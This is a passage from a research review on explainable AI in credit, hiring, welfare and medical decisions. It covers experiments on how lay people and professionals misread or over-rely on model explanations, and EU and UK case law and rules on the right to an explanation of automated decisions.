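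A further experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the number of rows and how much of the logic is shown. If salience matters, people should miss more false entries in a six-row list than in a one-row list, whether or not the list reveals the logic. If confirmatory information matters, people should accept flawed logic more often when they can see it, regardless of the number of rows. To test whether the missing income mattered, researchers could show all six inputs and mark income as "not considered". If people then challenged the refusal as often as they did with the data list, the omission would have caused the original problem.

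### How far the result carries

Participants could check the lender's data against a profile they knew to be true, which real applicants do not have. A real credit file also has far more than six entries. But real applicants have more at stake, which could make them search harder.

In the two flawed-logic cases, a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' prediction of missed payments. Participants therefore lost marks for the defensible opinion that someone with a late payment and heavy use of credit should be refused, whatever their income. Both people the tree had refused through flawed logic earned more than four times the average, so a participant would have done well just by believing that rich people should get credit cards.

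The experiment had no group that received no explanation, so it cannot show that any of the letters was better than a bare refusal. Belton and colleagues left out such a group because they thought that judgements made without any information about the decision would reveal little. It would have been useful for testing flawed logic, since the profile alone contained enough to object to. The letters' advantage over a bare refusal is more obvious for the false entry, because all four disclosed it and applicants cannot check what a lender has on file unless the lender tells them.

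The researchers recruited from a paid online panel and used a very simple algorithm for a single product. They warn that some findings may result from these choices. The ranking of the four letters depends on such details much more than the broad lesson does, which is that a firm should test how its explanations affect people's judgements and not only ask for their opinions.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

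People can read an explanation correctly and still misjudge the decision by drawing conclusions that the explanation does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the result would change if only one input changed. For each explanation, they answered four questions, including at least one that the explanation could not answer.

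The interviewees understood what was on the screen, but they rarely noticed when the screen did not contain the answer. Four of the nine used the sign and size of a SHAP score to infer which way the input should change. The impossibility theorem proved by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that this inference is unsafe in general. Seven assumed that the inputs named in a counterfactual had mattered most. In the loan example, an applicant who made this assumption and learned that 20% debt would have led to approval would wrongly conclude that debt had counted for more than the missed payment.

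Showing all three explanations side by side did not correct such misreadings. One person misread a curve as a ranking of inputs, then took the similar order of the SHAP scores as proof that the curve could be read that way. A chatbot that answered each question with a more suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that did, and tested it with 316 people. Participants practised on two applicants with either SHAP scores or curves, and then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The percentages of correct answers were:

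| Help during practice | SHAP scores, answerable questions | SHAP scores, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out what the explanation cannot show | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The same chatbot, which also supplies a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People given SHAP scores and only the note failed to choose "cannot tell" on about seven in ten of the unanswerable questions. Participants who used the chatbot became more accurate on answerable questions, which suggests they had not simply learned to pick "cannot tell" more often whatever the question. Extra practice is harder to rule out as a reason for their improvement, because the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for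 the others.

Despite these large differences in comprehension, the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand. Among people who saw SHAP scores, those whose chatbot only pointed out the limits understood the explanation better than those who had just the note, but rated the same explanation as less detailed. In the FCA's experiment, by contrast, people felt better informed but judged worse. A lender relying on ratings could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much an explanation helps people.

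*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) attributes such errors mainly to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand a system in more detail than they do. Clear presentation may strengthen this belief. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants were good at reading what explanations stated but poor at recognising what they left open. Explanations that were easy to read were also easy to over-interpret, while counterfactuals were harder to read but misled fewer people. That advantage may not be dependable, since seven of the nine interviewees in the 2025 study misread counterfactuals. Participants in the 2023 study also recognised missing information less often with decision trees than with logistic regression, so using a readable model does not remove the problem.

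People's feeling that they understand a system matters commercially because it seems to increase their trust. A statistical analysis by Truss and colleagues suggested that text from their language model increased trust partly by making people feel that they understood the system. The same people rated both their own trust and their own understanding, so this is weak evidence about cause. But if the analysis is right, a fluent explanation could increase trust without improving comprehension.

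### Wanting an explanation

Many studies of affected people measure only what they want or how they feel. The results are useful for understanding those preferences and feelings, but are easily mistaken for evidence that explanations work.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers varied each system's features at random, which let them estimate how much each one affected the choice:

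| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
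| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers did not value explanations more when wrongful rejections were more common. If they wanted explanations mainly to find errors, one might expect them to value explanations more as errors increased, though an explanation cannot reverse a rejection by itself. Wang and colleagues think that applicants may value fair procedure partly for its own sake. If so, an employer who explained a rejection could give applicants something they want, even if nobody found an error. However, the respondents saw only the words "Meaningful explanation" and did not have to understand an actual explanation.

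Job applicants in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) used a system that explained hiring decisions and rated its fairness 40% higher than traditional recruitment. They were comparing a new tool with their memories of past applications, which may well have included rejections they still resented. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, report that the public wants a right to an explanation when a lender refuses credit.

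For *AI Consumer Research*, also commissioned by the FCA, the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers in April 2026 about AI in personal finance. 55% were highly concerned that AI tools would make it harder to understand how decisions about their finances are made. This ranked eleventh of twelve concerns, well behind misuse of personal data (68%) and being left unprotected if something goes wrong (67%). When respondents chose up to three things that would make them more likely to use such tools, 32% picked clear rules to protect them and 21% picked a clear understanding of how the tool makes decisions and uses their data.

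In the same survey, 57% of respondents trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, but only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. Many people apparently recognise that a clear explanation can be wrong. The questions were about tools that help customers manage money, so the answers may not apply to explanations of loan refusals. Survey attitudes also do not predict whether someone would notice a misleading explanation in practice.

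### Advisers who contest decisions for other people

Someone accused of welfare fraud may lack both the time and the knowledge to study an explanation, and a wrong accusation can do serious harm. Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026) describes how government agencies using fraud detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their jobs or went bankrupt. Often the accused get no explanation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, which scored welfare applications for risk of fraud, disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended the pilot after criticism.

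Social counsellors help people in this position deal with the authorities. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with counsellors in three stages to design an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. They analysed what information the counsellors needed, turned this into requirements for the interface, and then built and evaluated rough and more polished versions of it.

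The counsellors prioritised information about procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel on reading them. Explanations could reveal grounds for contesting a decision, and they made the case easier to discuss with the client. Conversational explanations let the counsellors ask about anything that seemed odd. Schmude and colleagues conclude that human intervention remains crucial, because contesting a decision involves the counsellor, the client and the agency, and an interface covers only part of that work.

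Unlike the FCA's participants, counsellors handle many cases and can compare them, which gives them an advantage. An applicant who reads that one debt collection means rejection may accept the rule, but a counsellor who has seen it applied to several people with high incomes has more reason to question it. Counsellors could still make the same mistakes as the participants. If the confirmatory information effect is real, a counsellor who sees the model's logic may start checking whether the agency applied it correctly instead of whether it is sound. The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest that a conversational tool should make clear what each explanation cannot show, as well as answer counsellors' questions. Researchers could test both points by giving counsellors a mixture of sound and mistaken fraud flags, with and without the interface, and counting how many of the mistakes they catch.

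## Whether explanations improve the judgement of professionals

Counting caught mistakes is also a good way to test explanations for staff who use a model's advice to make decisions, such as loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts. Many rules rely on these staff to stop a wrong output before it harms anyone. Explanations are supposed to help them accept good advice and reject bad advice, but an explanation can easily make them better at one and worse at the other.

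### Over-reliance and how to measure it

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when the advice is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and explanations make the officer more willing to follow all of them. With invented figures, the result could be:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
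|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 84 |
| Rate of over-reliance | 40% | 60% |

The explanations improve the officer's overall accuracy, but the officer now misses 12 of the 20 errors instead of 8. Reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look like a success. The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. If a recession left only 60 of the 100 recommendations right and the officer's habits stayed the same, the officer would make 73 correct decisions with explanations and 75 without. With these habits, explanations raise accuracy only when the model is right more than two-thirds of the time.

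For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice* = (*final estimate* − *first estimate*) ÷ (*model's estimate* − *first estimate*)

A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means the person adopted its estimate. If an officer first puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 0.80, sees the model's estimate of 0.66 and settles on 0.73, the weight of advice is 0.5. This does not measure whether the change made the officer's estimate more accurate. If the missed payment on file is a clerical error and the true chance is 0.84, the change made the estimate less accurate.

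Researchers can detect over-reliance on advice only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct. Explanations that merely made people more likely to follow advice would have produced the same benefit.

### Two older experiments with bad advice

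In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. They varied whether participants could see the model's workings and whether it used two features or eight. On the 12 test apartments with a known price, the two-feature model's median error was about 16%. But it valued one apartment worth $649,000 at $1,190,000, and the eight-feature model made an almost equally large error.

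Participants who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large errors than those who could not, even though people could predict what such a model would do. This is probably because the extra information overloaded them. A transparent model may therefore help a validator who has a week to study it but hinder a clerk who has only five minutes.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which Jabbour, Wiens and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's ratings and three with ratings from a systematically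 biased model. A randomly chosen half also saw explanations based on the chest X-ray, such as heat maps of the regions that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much that changed, in percentage points:

| | Ratings only | Ratings with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. But even a 7.2-point gain would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm from the biased model.

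### Radiologists with a language model

Written reasoning gives a professional more to examine than a heat map does. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan.

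| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (points) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 65% for the first listed | 2.5 (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

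Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. That could plausibly explain the advantage over radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, but not the advantage over those who saw a single diagnosis, who followed wrong advice just as often as the group with the reasoning. The group with the reasoning followed correct advice somewhat more often, and also received it more often, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had improved its answers.

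Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of GPT-4's better answers. When they included only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. A regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured it. GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, so the study provides little evidence about how doctors handle bad advice.

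In this experiment, GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who reviewed its advice. The model and the radiologists may have diagnosed different cases correctly.

The user's expertise may matter more than the format of the explanation. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts diagnosed skin disease better with explained AI, largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect assistance did not mislead the primary care providers in the same study. However, the biased model in the *JAMA* trial badly misled clinicians, who were also professionals.

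### Bankers and recruiters who could see the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports the experiment closest to a loan officer's job. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. In each of 12 rounds, the bankers chose which of two applicants to lend to. The applicants were real people who had received a small sum that tripled in value and had decided how much of it to pay back. A banker earned whatever the chosen applicant had returned.

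Some professionals decided alone, while others got advice from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and strongly favoured men. Everyone who got advice also saw LIME scores, shown as plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. A woman's profile, for example, might show two minuses next to "Female". Gaudeul and colleagues also told people with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

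The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, even though the generic model's explanations openly showed its discrimination. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic model discriminated against them. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality.

They often ignored the model's advice, though. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Reviewers can therefore ignore much of a model's useful advice and still adopt its bias, so a high rate of overrides does not show that review is working.

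The payments make the result harder to interpret because they gave bankers a reason to follow the generic lending model, which was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' own checks (92% against 85%). In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which suggests that real bankers might do the same. All the advice came with LIME scores, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores reduced or increased discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results support that.

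### The pattern across 107 experiments

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, a review in the journal *Information Systems Frontiers*, analysed 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations. The number that measured each outcome shows what researchers have cared about:

| Outcome | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 51 |
| Acceptance of its advice | 37 |
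| Performance on the task | 35 |
| Understanding of the AI | 19 |
| Recognition of the AI's errors | 7 |

Only about one experiment in 15 measured the thing that a human reviewer is there to do.

Most of the experiments on acceptance found that explanations increased it. Some studies found that explanations improved task performance, but others found no improvement or a decline, which researchers attributed to causes such as information overload and confirmation bias. Haag's meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, also describes the earlier findings as inconsistent. Reinhard and colleagues note studies in which explanations improved people's overall performance but made them worse at identifying errors, as in the loan officer's table.

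However, in a study by Lee and Chew that the review covers, counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance on AI among both experts and laypeople. Other studies found that people relied too heavily on AI when they had no explanation.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to professionals. The review categorises participants as coming from universities or the online recruitment services Prolific, MTurk and Qualtrics, and only 19 of the experiments took domain expertise into account. Most experiments ran online, and many used a mock-up instead of a working AI system. The tasks can also be unlike any job. Another review, *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2023), lists experiments on classifying shapes and pumping up balloons. Reinhard and colleagues searched journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, so their review is a poor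 guide to what medical trials have found.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation is most likely to expose an error when checking it takes much less work than making the decision again. For example, a loan officer can check the date of a missed payment against one line of a bank statement, but cannot check a feature score this way. A heat map on an X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's diagnosis, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the diagnosis is right.

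Hunsicker, in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, describes a related mechanism. An explanation of a single prediction may reveal that the output is wrong by clashing with what the reviewer expects. This requires the reviewer to have expectations, which would help explain why it matters that reviewers know the subject. The mechanism also fits the FCA experiment, in which people given short explanations were good at spotting a false entry but objected less to bad logic.

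An explanation that is easy to understand can still be hard to check, and it can make a recommendation seem to need no further thought. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. The clinicians chose significantly worse treatments when the model's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

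None of the experiments above varied the effort of checking on its own, so this account of when explanations help is partly an inference. A lender could test it by giving some officers a reason as a feature score and others the same reason with a link to the underlying record.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before the model gives its own. They then have something to compare the advice with, and cannot simply agree with it. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the surgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages:

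| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a heat map | 88.5% |

The surgeons still benefited from advice they received after forming a view. The heat map added no statistically significant improvement. No group saw the advice first. Because the stages always came in the same order, extra time with the scans may account for part of the gain.

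Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support that counts against having reviewers decide before they see advice. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy significantly when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. If that holds generally, deciding first protects reviewers from bad advice but also leads them to disregard some good advice.

Having reviewers decide before seeing the model's output is more often worthwhile when their purpose is to catch errors than when it is to reach the best diagnosis quickly. It also leaves a record of their first judgement. If a loan officer's first judgement was "approve" and the final one was "refuse", the lender can later find out whether the model corrected or misled the officer, which it could not do from a file containing only the final decision.

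### Human review as a safeguard

In the loan officer's table, review without explanations does not improve on the model's accuracy, because the officer catches 12 errors and introduces 12 new ones. With explanations, accuracy rises but the officer catches fewer of the model's errors. An organisation should therefore prefer explanations if its aim is accuracy, but they make it less able to keep a promise to customers that a person will catch the model's mistakes.

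Many failures of human review are unrelated to explanations. The EU paper describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to review automated welfare debts approved many without checking them properly, because their targets rewarded volume.

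The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation can supply only part of that information.

Fear of blame can also distort a reviewer's judgement, and a better explanation would not remove the incentives it creates. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, some of whom worried that they or their colleagues would default to an AI's decision in a busy hospital. Mansi and Riedl point out that doctors who expect to be liable for ignoring the AI may hesitate to overrule it, while doctors who expect to be liable whatever happens may ignore it.

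Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm. A lender could run such a test by planting cases with known errors among its loan officers' ordinary work, at the usual pace, and recording how many errors they catch and how many correct recommendations they overturn. The planted cases should include false entries, flawed logic and discrimination, since an officer who is good at finding one may miss the others. Fifty planted errors would give a rough estimate. If officers caught 30 of them, their true detection rate would probably lie between 46% and 74%.

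## Whether explanations satisfy European rights to explanation

How well staff review a model's output also affects which laws apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so a lender whose officers genuinely reconsider each case may fall outside it. A lender it covers may automate a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the lender must also let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and get a human to intervene. The article does not mention an explanation, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to one.

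### What the GDPR left unclear

The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but cannot create a right by itself. The binding text, in Articles 13 to 15, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that this gave people only a limited right to be informed about how a system works. Others replied that people cannot use their right to contest a decision unless they know the reasons for it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) takes the second view and adds that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into their national laws.

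Courts also disagreed about what an explanation should contain. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court held that a company had to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought people should also get the reasons for their own result. Under the Amsterdam approach, the refused loan applicant would learn that missed payments generally count for more than debt, but not that the two together led to this refusal.

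### SCHUFA: who has to explain a score

The Court of Justice first had to decide who owes the explanation. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ could not get a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

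The administrative court in Wiesbaden pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, OQ might have nobody to ask for an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, and the lender would have the duty but could not fulfil it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap by ruling that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

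This puts the duty on the organisation that has the information. It also leaves open what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A lender that often approves people with low scores could say that the bureau's score does not determine its decisions, and the bureau might then not have to explain the score under these rules.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: a ten-euro phone contract

The dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation ended with a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it, and lost in October 2019.

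Before that ruling, the agency had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It added nothing afterwards, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court. As *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU's judgment, records, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to disclose at least:

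- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula that produced the score;
- the value it had given her on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

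The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. The court based the right on the article itself, which is binding, and used Recital 71 only to interpret it. The right mainly exists to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it. CK, whose data the agency had used, could therefore require it to explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

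The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear account of equal weighting would not meet this requirement if the assessment that led to the refusal had worked differently. The Court required the agency to explain how it had reached the real result and why that result differed from the one it had sent to CK.

The Court also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot refuse to explain its model because the model is complex. The expert's list would therefore not have been a sufficient explanation for CK. The Court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula alongside a plain account, and a simple formula, such as the loan scorecard with its two deductions, may be sufficient.

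According to the judgment, the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release is not binding, but the addition fits the judgment's requirement to explain the procedure and principles.

The Court said it could be sufficient to tell people how variations in their data would have changed the result. This is encouraging for supporters of counterfactual explanations, but the Court presented such variations as one possible approach and left the decision to the national court. It also referred to the "extent" to which variations matter, which suggests that a single example chosen by the company would not be enough.

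A different part of Article 15 entitles people to see the data held about them, which lets them check whether the data are correct. An applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment can therefore ask for both the file and the explanation.

### When a company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires weighing the interests on each side in every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

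This prevents a company from judging its own claim to secrecy, but it does not guarantee the applicant a fuller explanation. The authority may agree that some of the information should stay secret. It could also have difficulty assessing the disputed information if that is a large model and not a list of weights.

Draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), would let a company limit an explanation if it has a genuine intellectual property interest or can show a risk that people would game the system. A general worry about economic interests would not be enough. The company would still have to explain as much as possible, state that it had left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain or go to court.

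### Enforcement since the rulings

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it. An Austrian court later applied the judgment to a credit agency that had denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court found that calculating the agency's scores counted as automated decision-making because third parties relied substantially on them when deciding on contracts. The court required the agency to explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied.

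PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports other cases that followed. In September 2025, the Austrian authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

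The Uber fine is much larger but less informative about what makes a good explanation. The French data protection authority, which worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, confirms in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the fine is €824,990,000. That is about 1.9% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4%. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports its argument that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

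The case was about a lack of human review and of information for drivers, so the Dutch authority did not have to choose between feature scores, counterfactuals or any other explanation method. Uber's appeal could change the outcome. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

### New rights for borrowers

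Borrowers have had another route since 20 November 2026, when the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for an explanation whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The GDPR right depends on a solely automated decision, so a lender could avoid it by adding genuine human review. Under the directive, human review makes no difference to the right to an explanation. The AI Act's provisions overlap with these two laws but serve partly different people:

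| Provision | Who must provide what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for the decision or score gives the affected person meaningful information about the logic | The decision is solely automated and has significant effects |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender gives the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks and its effect on the decision | The assessment involves automated processing of personal data |
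| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer gives the organisation using the system what it needs to interpret the output | The system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer designs the system so that people can oversee it | The system is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system explains its role and the main elements of the decision to the affected person | The decision relies on a high-risk system, has significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |

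A proposed right to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of credit assessments overlaps with the GDPR, which may confuse lenders and consumers. A document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official publications, warns that the small differences in wording would have been harmless if credit scores did not count as automated decisions, but that after *SCHUFA* the scores do count.

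Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. The article's third paragraph limits it to cases where other EU law does not already provide a right to explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive now gives borrowers that right. If Górski is correct, the high compliance score that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP under Article 86 does not directly apply to consumer loans.

The wording also supports a narrower exception, because another law displaces Article 86 only "to the extent" that it provides the right. If a bank officer seriously considers an AI system's score before refusing someone a mortgage, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages. Article 86 could still apply, since it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output. State and colleagues, whose study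 concerns credit, call the relevance of the AI Act's right "undeniable". Metikos and Ausloos, in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, expect the GDPR cases to help courts with the many questions that the newer right leaves open.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. This does not by itself postpone the right in Article 86, which is in a separate chapter on market surveillance and remedies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, which the Act defines in the same chapter as Articles 13 and 14. Anyone who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face the objection that no system yet counted as high-risk.

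### Looser limits on automation

UK law now treats when companies may automate decisions separately from what they must tell people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other data, a company no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data.

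Article 22C requires the company to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to add detail through regulations. "Information about" a decision could mean less than the explanation CK was entitled to. UK law also keeps a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but UK courts do not have to follow the CJEU's recent judgments when they interpret that right.

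The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about these rules until 29 May 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) describes the draft as the regulator's first detailed interpretation of the changes. A refused applicant in the UK therefore has a clear right to challenge an automated decision, but less certainty than an EU applicant about how much the lender must explain.

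The European Commission proposed a similar shift in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also clarify that companies may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This was still a proposal in August 2026. CK relied on a right in Article 15 that covers decisions defined in Article 22, so any change to Article 22 could affect who gets an explanation.

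### What legal experts made of the methods

State and colleagues asked specialists in the GDPR to judge common explanation methods. They contacted about thirty, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and also conducted six interviews. The experts imagined advising a bank that had trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on German credit data. The model classified 81.5% of applicants correctly. Each expert saw explanations of one correct and one incorrect refusal.

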